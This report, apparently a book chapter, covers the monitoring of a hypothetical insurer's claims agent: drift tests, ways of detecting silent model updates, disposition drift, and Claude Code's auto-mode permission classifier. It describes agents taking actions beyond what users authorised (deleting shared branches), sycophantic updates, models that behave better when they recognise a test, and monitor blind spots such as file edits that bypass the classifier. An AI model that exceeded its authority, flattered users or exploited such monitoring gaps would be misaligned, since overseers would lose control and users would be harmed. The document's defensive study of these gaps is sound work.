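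To tell a harmful shift from a harmless one, the insurer needs labels, which record which decisions were right. These often come late. A customer may appeal against a refusal after three months, and a well-forged invoice may never be discovered. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes reproducing the observed change in older data whose labels are known. The same shift can have different causes, which need separate treatment. If the amounts on invoices rise sharply, repairs may have become more expensive, or the scanning software may have started to drop decimal points. To test the second cause, the insurer could remove the decimal points from some of last year's invoices, run the agent on them again and count the errors. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating population changes from data faults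 generally improved estimates of both current performance and the benefit of a fix. The method can't reproduce a change that nobody has observed, such as a new kind of forgery.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many artificial ones. At the insurer, an AI model could judge all 10,000 of a day's actions, while people review a random 300. The estimated error rate is then

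judge's rate on unreviewed actions + (reviewers' rate − judge's rate on reviewed actions)

In one example, the judge finds errors in 6% of the unreviewed actions and 5% of the reviewed ones, while human reviewers find errors in 4% of the reviewed ones. The estimated error rate is then 6% + (4% − 5%) = 5%, where the term in brackets corrects the judge's bias. If the judge and the reviewers disagree on only three of the 300 reviewed actions, the standard error falls from about 1.1 percentage points with human labels alone to about 0.6. If the judge is poor, its labels improve the estimate little, and the method can give them less weight.

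Zhang and colleagues define a shift as harmful when the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds the baseline rate by more than a chosen tolerance. Their test raises an alarm only when a lower bound on the average error rate exceeds an upper bound on the baseline rate plus the tolerance. The lower bound is valid at all times, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, regardless of the judge's quality. In trials on image classification, language-model monitoring and a telecommunications task, the method gave more accurate and timely results than existing methods that used either only true labels or no true labels.

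The guarantee requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of current traffic, so an insurer whose staff review only flagged actions could not rely on it. Averaging over the whole period also delays alarms. If the error rate is 5% for 100 days and then jumps to 9%, the average will not exceed 7% until another 100 days have passed. With a tolerance of two points, there would be no alarm before then, even if the error rate were measured perfectly. The insurer could restart the average every month, but would have to divide its permitted error among the restarts.

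Other methods use no new labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes one by Amoukou and colleagues, in which a second model learns to estimate the first model's errors and the test looks for a rise in those estimates. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents an algorithm, D3M, with a proof that it detects shifts that damage performance and resists raising alarms about shifts that do not. The proof holds only under certain assumptions about how the data change, and some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. For example, if a court ruling makes a whole class of refusals wrong, the claims and the agent's decisions may look the same as before, so no test that uses only those can detect the change. Even a small random sample of fully investigated claims gives the insurer some protection against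 this.

### A risk score for US veterans

Few operators seem to plan for such checks. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, measured drift in the Care Assessment Needs score, which the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide to estimate a patient's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. The statistical model behind the score was trained on records from 2016 and deployed in January 2019. Kolla and colleagues applied the model's original coefficients to 27.8 million yearly records of 7.2 million veterans. They took one score per patient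 each December from 2016 to 2020, compared it with the patient's outcome by the following March, and treated the top 10% of scores as high risk.

| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients who went into hospital or died | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| High-risk patients who did so (precision) | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| False positive rate | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Correct classifications (accuracy) | 89.9% | 89.9% |

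Accuracy did not change, because a fall in correct warnings cancelled out a rise in correct all-clears. The area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, was also stable. But precision fell by four percentage points, and the system wrongly labelled about 18,300 more patients as high risk. Anyone who monitored only accuracy and the area under the curve would have missed this drift. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift before the COVID-19 pandemic.

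Most of the fall in precision follows from the lower number of hospital stays and deaths. The score always marks about a tenth of patients as high risk, regardless of how many are in danger. It found 48% of the cases in both years. With that share held constant, the drop in the rate of hospital stays and deaths from 3.8% to 3.0% would by itself have reduced precision to about 14.4%. Kolla and colleagues also found marked changes in 19 inputs, including clinic visits and laboratory results. However, retraining the model without the inputs they suspected did not reduce the drift, so the evidence that those inputs caused it is weak. The lower number of hospital stays is also hard to interpret, because some patients who needed a hospital may not have gone during the pandemic.

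The drift affected another figure that health service managers used, the share of high-risk patients who receive palliative care. This share barely moved, from 2.9% for the 2018 scores to 2.8% for those from 2020, but the group of patients receiving the care changed. Over the same period, the share of these recipients who neither went into hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%.

The study is strong evidence that a deployed model can lose precision without losing accuracy, because it is very large and includes actual outcomes. But it covers a single health system, and its yearly scores cannot show how quickly a monthly or weekly test would have detected the change.

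### Choosing the baseline

Every test in this section depends on what the insurer treats as normal. A moving baseline, such as the previous week, adapts to growth and new products, but it can hide slow drift. Suppose the agent refuses 20% of 3,500 weekly claims and the rate rises by 0.2 percentage points each week. The difference between one week and the next has a standard deviation of nearly one point, so a weekly comparison will almost never reveal the rise. After a year, the agent would be refusing more than 30% of claims. If each week were instead compared with the first, the increase would exceed three standard deviations after about 15 weeks.

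Averages over a long period can hide a change in the same way. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the Mayo Clinic's monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. One of them, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, produced no output on a growing share of scans through much of 2024, while the running average failure rate stayed below 5%. The annual review traced many of the failures to large, finely sliced images from a new type of scanner. In the meantime, specialists had to outline the arteries by hand for each failed scan, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44.

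A fixed baseline avoids this problem but gradually goes out of date. If the insurer compares January with July, it will get an alarm about burst pipes every winter. It can instead compare each month with the same month a year earlier, or adjust for the type of claim before testing. Cook and colleagues set limits for counts, such as weekly runs, from data collected before the current calendar year. For scanner settings and patient characteristics, they start from the data used to develop the algorithm and may extend the accepted range once the algorithm has performed adequately on the new values.

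The insurer could apply the same rule to its own baselines, keeping a fixed reference alongside the moving one and replacing it only after checking whether a sample of recent decisions was correct. It should log each replacement, the reason for it and who approved it. Otherwise someone could silence an alarm by declaring last month's behaviour normal, and an auditor would have no way to find out.

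## Detecting that the underlying model has changed

A drift alarm does not show where the drift came from, and the insurer cannot inspect one likely source, the model itself. The insurer's software requests a model by name for each claim, and the provider decides what runs under that name. The provider may train the model further, change the standing instructions it adds to each request, or quantize the model (store its numbers at lower precision), which makes it cheaper to run. The insurer's log records the version the provider reported, but the insurer cannot confirm that two answers with the same version label came from the same system.

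Some changes surprise the provider too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran with altered instructions on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In 2023, OpenAI offered two dated versions of GPT-4, from March and June, so researchers could put the same questions to both. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared them and found large differences. Accuracy on 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%. The March version gave an opinion on 98% of survey questions and the June version on 22%. Other results improved. For example, an agent built on GPT-4 answered 1% of a set of multi-step questions correctly in March and 38% in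 June, partly because the March version had often ignored the format the agent's software expected.

Random variation between runs explains little of this change. When the researchers ran the survey twice on the same version of GPT-3.5, an older model, 3% to 7% of its answers changed, compared with 27% between the March and June versions.

The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written and passed their tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version had begun to enclose its code in formatting marks, which stop a program from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June version solved 70% of the problems, against 52% for the March version. The June version wrote better code, but it would have broken any product that ran its output directly.

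*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the paper's first version, argues that the paper showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour in response to particular prompts, but not in its capability. That version's test of whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers used only primes. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite", so neither could tell the two apart.

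Chen and colleagues later added their own composite numbers to the test. The March version scored 84% on the new set, where always answering "prime" would have scored 50%. The critics had chosen composites with no factor below 30, but about two thirds of all composites in the range are even or end in 5, and the March version could apparently recognise many of these easier ones. Most of its advantage over the June version depended on an instruction to reason step by step, which the June version did not follow. Without that instruction, the March version scored 60% and the June version 51%.

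The insurer needs to know whether the model's formatting or its decisions have changed, because each requires a different repair. If the model starts to put payment details in a new format, a programmer can adapt the software that reads them. If it starts to pay different claims, somebody has to examine its decisions. The insurer can tell the two apart by scoring test answers twice, once as they arrive and once with the formatting removed.

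### Tests that need only the text

Unlike Chen and colleagues, who knew they were comparing two versions, a deployer usually has to find out whether the model has changed. The simplest evidence is the text the model writes.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had language models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They measured features of each text, such as its length, reading ease and emotional tone, and compared the distributions with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests. Word count worked as well as far more elaborate measures. Reading ease and the number of common verbs did not separate the models reliably.

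An update may reach only part of the traffic while the sample is being collected, so Dima and colleagues also compared collections that mixed texts from two models in slightly different proportions. With 11,000 texts per collection, a test on word count detected a three-percentage-point difference in the mix in 97% of comparisons and a two-point difference in none. A rate of zero is odd, because a test at the 5% level should raise an alarm about 5% of the time by chance. The compared collections probably shared many texts, and the limit of detection would be less sharp with fresh samples.

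In another experiment, the researchers added a line to the instructions for Meta's Llama 3 calling the model "the darkest and saddest LLM ever", after an order to ignore that line. Individual book reviews looked normal, but their average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. A line calling the model the happiest ever also lowered the average, to 0.48. The test detected both changes, but the second result did not reveal what the added line said.

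The method needs a lot of text. Each test uses 11,000 texts of about 280 tokens, or about three million tokens in total. That would cost about $37 at the 2025 price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, $12 per million tokens. Most of the comparisons were between separate OpenAI models, since retired, which probably differed more than a model changes in a routine update.

The test in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) needs only about 250 answers from each source, ten continuations of each of 25 text fragments. It calculates the maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets of answers. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token, so the test doesn't use embeddings.

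In simulations at the 5% significance level, the test detected quantized or watermarked versions of a model in a median of 77% of trials, though it did much worse on the mildest form of quantization. It also detected most versions that had been given a small amount of further training, even when that training used computer code and the test fragments came from Wikipedia. A test can therefore sometimes detect a change unrelated to its questions.

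In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a network address at which one of nine companies serves a model. All the endpoints served Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, so the researchers could run the originals and compare. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from the originals, and no single test cost more than a dollar. One company's version of a small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 did. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this, and its code and data are public, so others can repeat the work.

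A model can change without getting worse. Across pairs of endpoints, the measured distance between the two explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on a programming test. If the insurer rents a closed model, it also has no published original to compare against. It can compare today's answers with those it saved last month, but last month's model may already have been faulty.

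### Tracking log probabilities

Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible token. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities with the answer. These show how close other tokens came to being chosen, which the answer alone does not. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues therefore send a one-letter prompt, "x", and ask for one token in reply.

The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, because the provider processes each request alongside those of other customers and on different machines. The test compares averages to allow for this:

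S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the first sample, bᵢ is its average in the second, and n is the number of different tokens returned. If three tokens averaged −0.5, −1.6 and −2.9 last week and −0.6, −1.4 and −3.2 this week, S is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2. Randomly reshuffling the two samples, as for maximum mean discrepancy, shows whether a value this large would be unusual by chance.

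The researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, some of them barely changed. They scored each detection method by how often it rated an altered model as more different from the original than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.92, a set of 100 algebra questions 0.88, and the method of Gao and colleagues 0.67. The margins of error of the first two overlap, so it is uncertain whether log-probability tracking is more accurate overall, but it is much cheaper. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions. Log-probability tracking also detected full fine-tuning (further training of all the model's weights) after a single step, but every method had difficulty detecting lighter training that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

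The low cost made a large field test possible. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. Testing every hour at the usual 5% significance level would have raised about 85,000 false alarms, so they used a much stricter rule. Each hour, the software compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. It reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

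An S of 1.0 means the probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The field rule therefore did not flag most of the small changes that the method could detect in the laboratory. Like other comparisons with a moving baseline, it would also tend to miss a gradual change, such as a release that moved a tenth of the traffic to a new model each day.

The run found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, where a customer might expect the most stability. This partly reflects the sample, since companies that mainly host open models ran about 150 of the endpoints. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.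 The 37 suspected changes are well supported, but none is confirmed.

The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when called through OpenRouter, which ended one-token tests there.

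### Prompts on which the model is undecided

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, come close to this sensitivity using only the model's text output. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's answers, to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. For most prompts, one token is far more probable than the rest, and a small change to the model doesn't alter the answer. But for a few prompts, which they call border inputs, the top two tokens are almost equally probable, and even a tiny change can alter which one the model picks. They prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes ever easier to detect if the top two tokens are tied, and undetectable if one is more probable.

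Ties are common enough in practice because computers round their numbers and a busy server adds small variations. Without these effects, exact ties should almost never occur. The software finds ties by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. This worked on roughly three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints.

The insurer would then record 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later ask for three more answers to each. Suppose the model first answered one input with "the" 26 times and "a" 24 times. After an update, it might answer "the" every time. An unchanged model would also give the same answer to that input all three times in about a quarter of checks (2 × 0.5³), so the method uses several inputs. An unchanged model would do this on all five inputs only about once in a thousand checks.

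On a larger set of altered models, this method scored 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year, while the method of Gao and colleagues, adapted to zero temperature, scored 0.88 and cost $67. The researchers then checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then away from it for another four, so an operator using this rule would learn of a change at least four days late.

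One of the eight changes has a documented cause. Together AI's public changelog shows that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion, so customers who kept using the old name got the new model. Another changelog entry may explain two more.

| Method | What it needs | Cost | Result on live services |
|---|---|---:|---|
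| Dima and colleagues | Thousands of texts | About $37 a test | Not tried on an unannounced update |
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 answers | Under $1 a test | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the published model |
| Log probabilities | One token and its probabilities | $0.14 a year, hourly | 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints |
| Border inputs | A few one-word answers | $2.20 a year, hourly | 8 changes at 53 endpoints |

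The insurer could easily afford either of the last two. An alarm would show that the output had changed, but new server software can cause that as well as a new model. To learn whether the change affects claimants, the insurer has to test how the model behaves.

### From a changed model to changed conduct

Kaplan uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting that its operator may stop it. In the main test of disposition drift, two versions of a model answer 30 questions, and another AI model classifies the answers as acceptable or not.

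In 40 set-ups, Kaplan compared a model with itself on questions about self-interest, which test whether a model seeks more resources or access than its task needs. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40, as many as chance predicts. The smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, which was about 3 percentage points for a model that answered acceptably 95% of the time and 6.5 to 11 points for less consistent models.

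Detecting smaller changes takes many more questions. If 30 questions can reveal a drift of 8 points, the insurer needs 120 to reveal 4. Rare misconduct requires far more, since distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version. A better classifier would help little, because the current one caused only 2% to 16% of the variation. The classifier's mistakes also largely cancel out if it makes the same ones before and after the model changes. They will not cancel out if the classifier itself changes, so the insurer should run it on its own computers instead of renting it from a provider that may update it.

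Kaplan found that reasoning before answering can hide a model's drift. A reasoning model received further training on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. Compared with a version trained only on correct advice, its rate of acceptable answers to the self-interest questions was 30 points lower with reasoning off, but only 1.2 points lower with reasoning on, a difference too small to detect. In a separate run, about 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide roughly four fifths of the drift. An insurer that tests its agent with full reasoning and later shortens the reasoning to save money could therefore deploy an agent with a tendency that the test didn't show. It should test both settings and log which one was in use.

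These were two small open models that Kaplan had altered on purpose. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a change in a commercial service. They studied how ChatGPT models respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In each test, another AI model played such a person for 20 turns, and graders marked good conduct, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and bad conduct, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

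In early October 2025, the researchers tested the model that OpenAI offered to developers as "gpt-5-chat-latest". They compared the results with those of an earlier project that had used the same 14 opening messages in mid-August. The model had shown about ten times as much bad conduct as good in August, but by October it showed more good than bad, by a similar factor, and its name had not changed. Differences between the two projects' procedures could explain part of this shift, but GPT-4o gave roughly the same results in both months, which makes that less likely. Developers did have some warning that the name would not always refer to the same model, because it contains the word "latest".

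This change was an improvement, but a deployer that had built its safeguards around the August model would still have needed to know about it. Otherwise, it might have kept filters that had become unnecessary or relied on results that no longer applied.

### Two failures on the provider's side

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. A test that detects any change in a model would probably have correctly flagged the update when it appeared. But it would also have flagged a harmless update, so the alert would not have been enough to decide whether to keep this one.

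User satisfaction is a poor guide in such a case because many people enjoy flattery. Kirgis and colleagues argue that sycophancy encourages engagement and attachment, so a company that tracks ratings or time spent may mistake a harmful update for a success. Measuring sycophancy directly is better, but it requires a baseline. When they tested GPT-5 later that year, it was less sycophantic than GPT-4o but still flattered the user nearly once per turn, so an alert triggered by any flattery would have fired for both models.

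Anthropic's failure was harder to see from outside. In 2025 the company reported that three infrastructure bugs had made its model Claude's answers worse. Chauvin and colleagues note that the problem went undetected for weeks, although at its peak it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routing error can cause this kind of fault without any change to the model's weights, by sending some requests to badly configured servers.

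Both field rules described above would probably have missed it. If 16% of responses are faulty, the average log probabilities move by only 16% of the difference between faulty and normal responses. S would have exceeded 1.0 only if the faulty servers had changed a typical token's probability about 500-fold. With border inputs, such a fault could shift the mix of answers by at most 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rule required a shift of about 0.5. More sensitive settings would detect smaller faults but would also cause more false alarms.

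Customer complaints can also signal that the model has changed, but they are ambiguous. Any model gives some bad answers, and people may complain about a model that has not deteriorated. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* cites a popular explanation for such complaints, that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations the more they use it.

The insurer's own records would have revealed the fault only slowly. Suppose its reviewers normally override 4% of proposals, but 8% of those from faulty servers. With 16% of requests affected, the overall rate rises to 4.6%, an increase of about half the daily rate's standard deviation. A cumulative sum chart takes about a month to detect a shift of that size. Customers can't tell which server produced each answer, but the provider can, so it can compare servers and detect the fault sooner.

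### Changes that fixed questions miss

A fixed set of questions can reveal only changes that affect the answers to those questions. Short tests, for example, can miss changes in how a model behaves over a long conversation. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often in ChatGPT's chat interface, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of a conversation and GPT-5 did so increasingly towards the end. A one-question test, or an average over the whole conversation, would have missed this difference.

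A model's behavior can also depend on how it is accessed. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad conduct when the researchers used it through OpenAI's API as in the chat interface, although OpenAI's documentation describes the two as closely matched. The insurer should therefore send its test cases through the same software as real claims, with the same instructions and tools.

A provider could also recognise the tests, because a customer who sends the letter "x" every hour is easy to identify. A dishonest provider could then keep an old model running just for that prompt. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues think this would be risky for the provider, because inconsistencies could show up elsewhere and being caught would do more damage than an undisclosed update.

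The model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions at 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. Drift was no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests, so recognition probably did not distort these results. But the drift came from training on bad advice, and Kaplan did not study a model that hides its tendencies on purpose, which could pass any test it recognises.

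The insurer can reduce these problems by replaying archived claims, with names and account numbers replaced, among the day's ordinary traffic. It should compare the decisions one by one, because changes that cancel out don't show up in totals. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four percentage points between March and June 2023, yet 12% of its answers changed. If 12% of decisions changed in a replay of 200 claims, reviewers would have 24 cases to read and could judge whether the new decisions were better or worse.

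## Adjusting the oversight policy from logged results

The insurer's oversight policy holds any action that the monitor scores at 0.70 or above for review. That threshold determines how many cases reach the reviewers and how many harmful actions go through unreviewed. The insurer needs a way to tell whether another threshold would work better, and a safe way to switch to it.

### Comparing thresholds on saved runs

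The log contains a score for every action, so the insurer can apply a new threshold to the saved scores and count the flags without trying it on customers. At the current threshold of 0.70, one day's actions produced 278 flags. At 0.60, the same day might have produced 410, more than the reviewers can read. At 0.85, the kitchen payment, which scored 0.81, would have gone out unflagged.

This kind of replay works only if the threshold doesn't affect what the agent does. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) allows it where a person steps in only after the agent has finished. If the software either accepts a completed claim or sends it to a reviewer, the agent's work is the same under any threshold. But if a reviewer blocks a payment halfway through a claim, the agent may ask for another document or try another account, and the saved run doesn't contain those steps. The insurer would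 then have to run the agent again under the new policy, or simulate it.

READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, is a procedure for choosing a threshold and testing the choice. For each candidate threshold it uses four quantities:

- c, the share of cases that the system accepts without review
- a, the success rate among those accepted cases
- h, the success rate among cases that go to a reviewer
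- R, the reliability of the whole arrangement: R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

If every review costs the same, the cheapest policy is the one with the largest c whose R still meets the target.

Chatrath and colleagues applied this to 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer. The policy accepted answers whose confidence reached a threshold and sent the rest to review. The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases, with a target reliability of 76%, and tested it on the other half. Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy but needed very different amounts of review.

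| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct without any review (first half of cases) | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Correct among accepted cases | 78% | 84% |
| Reliability of the whole arrangement | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest h at which the policy still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better indicator of which of its answers were wrong. If the policy had picked the same share of its cases (29.6%) at random, reliability would have been only about 78% (0.704 × 0.725 + 0.296 × 0.9).

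No clinician reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review succeeds 90% of the time, which may be generous because the policy sends reviewers the cases that were hardest for the system. The last row of the table shows how much the results depend on this assumption. The comparison at a single target is also rough, because a system that reports only a few confidence levels allows only a few thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels, and the only threshold that met the requirement sent every case to review.

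A threshold that looks best on saved cases does so partly by luck. Chatrath and colleagues therefore required each policy to beat the target by five percentage points on the first half of the cases. On the second half, the lower end of its confidence interval had to reach the target. Across the targets they tried, 95% of policies chosen with the margin passed, compared with 46% of those chosen without it. One system, GLM-5.2, reached an estimated 76.2% with only 10.9% of cases reviewed, but failed because its lower bound was 72.5%. The insurer could do the same by choosing a threshold on March's claims and testing it on April's.

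### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped paying attention. In auto mode, a second AI model acts as a classifier and approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

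Claude Code can always read and search files without going through the classifier. It can also edit files inside the user's project without this check, because the user can review those changes later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go through two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict and blocks when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model examines the same information again, reasoning before it decides, and clears most false alarms. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve a bad action, and the tools' outputs, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker.

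| Test | Cases | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless actions blocked, in real use by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 overeager actions, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 30%. The 52 leave out actions that nobody noticed, as do the employee reports that OpenAI used. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

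When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the session if it is running unattended. A single false alarm therefore usually leads to only one retry. The insurer could similarly send a claim to a reviewer after three blocked payments.

Applied to the claims agent's 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless actions a day, Anthropic's rates for real use would give these results:

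| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful actions flagged | 93 | 83 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 842 | 40 |
| Total flags | 935 | 123 |
| Harmful actions missed | 7 | 17 |

The fast filter misses fewer harmful actions, but the insurer's reviewers can read only 300 of its 935 flags. If they picked those at random, they would see about 30 harmful actions. With both stages, they would see 83 and have 177 reviews left over.

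But the insurer can't assume it would get these rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as a request to clean up files without making clear which ones. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. More than a third of all actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agent made them by editing project files. Among the 160 actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 32% of the authorized ones. At those rates, the claims agent would generate nearly 3,200 flags a day, of which only about 30 would be correct. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the kind of work tested and don't consider the two results contradictory.

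A different threshold might not have helped much, because the classifier often lacked the rule it needed. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and two competing agents on the same 128 tasks, along with others, and recorded every action the agents submitted for approval. The agents' permission checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. Of those 143 actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output, such as a rule that the agent could delete only the user's own files.

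Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the recorded actions to the checkers without executing them, changing one condition at a time. Stronger models did not reliably help. One appeared to cut misses from ten to one out of 24, but only because it refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. It also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set, up from 23. Adding one sentence that stated the missing rule worked much better. Misses fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions.

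The insurer should therefore check the rules in its policy before it adjusts the threshold. A written rule that the agent may pay only the customer or the named repairer would cover the kitchen payment directly. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice than in the experiment, because Yang and colleagues took their rules from the benchmark's answer key, so those rules had no gaps. When each of the study's three agents reran the 128 tasks with the rules in the request, none proposed an action outside its authority in any of the 384 runs. A replay could not have revealed this, because it keeps the recorded actions fixed.

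### Misses that the review log cannot show

With both stages in place, the insurer's log would show 123 reviewed cases a day, 83 of them harmful. It would show the same if the monitor had missed 170 harmful actions instead of 17, because nobody reads the cases that the monitor passes. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail and warns that past decisions hide the outcomes that a risk score is supposed to predict. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court.

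The insurer can use the 123 reviewed cases to judge a higher threshold, because it knows which cases were harmful and can count how many of the harmful ones that threshold would have let through. It can't judge a lower threshold this way, because the reviewed cases don't show how many more harmful actions would have been sent for review.

Reviewers can fill this gap by using the 177 spare daily reviews on a random sample of the 9,877 actions that the monitor did not flag. Those 9,877 actions include 17 harmful ones, so reviewers would find about one every three days (177 × 17 / 9,877 = 0.3 a day). They read one unflagged action in 56, so each harmful action they find represents about 56. After 30 days they would typically have found nine, which gives an estimate of 17 misses a day with a standard error of between five and six. If they found none in 30 days, the insurer could be 95% confident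 that the monitor missed fewer than about six a day. Both calculations assume that reviewers recognise every harmful action they read, so the true figures would be somewhat higher.

The insurer could find more misses by concentrating reviews where misses are likely. The fast filter flags 812 actions a day that the second stage then clears, and about ten of the 17 misses are among them. If reviewers used all 177 spare reviews on this group, they would find about two harmful actions a day. But they would never see the other seven misses, and the insurer would not find out if that number rose to 70.

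A compromise is to sample both groups at different rates and correct for the difference. Suppose reviewers read 48 of the 812 cleared actions and 129 of the remaining 9,065. An action in the first group has a 5.9% chance of selection and one in the second has a 1.4% chance. Each miss then counts as one divided by its chance of selection:

estimated misses = sum of 1 / (chance of selection) over the misses found

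Each miss found in the first group counts as about 17 misses, and each one found in the second counts as about 70. Without these weights, the insurer would conclude that most misses came from the group it had searched most thoroughly.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives a rule for dividing the reviews. If m is the predicted probability that a case in a group is harmful, the case's chance of selection should be proportional to √(m(1 − m)). The example's split of 48 and 129 follows this rule. Over a month, this would reduce the standard error from about 5.6 misses a day to 4.6. The gain is modest, and in one of the paper's simulations the variance under equal sampling was only about 8% above the best possible. The rule also needs a minimum chance of selection for every case, because a single find among actions with a 0.01% chance would add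 10,000 to the estimate.

Like the drift test by Zhang and colleagues, their method can combine an AI model's guess about every case with human labels for a few. It also allows for unequal chances of selection:

estimate = average of [guess + (label − guess) / (chance of selection)]

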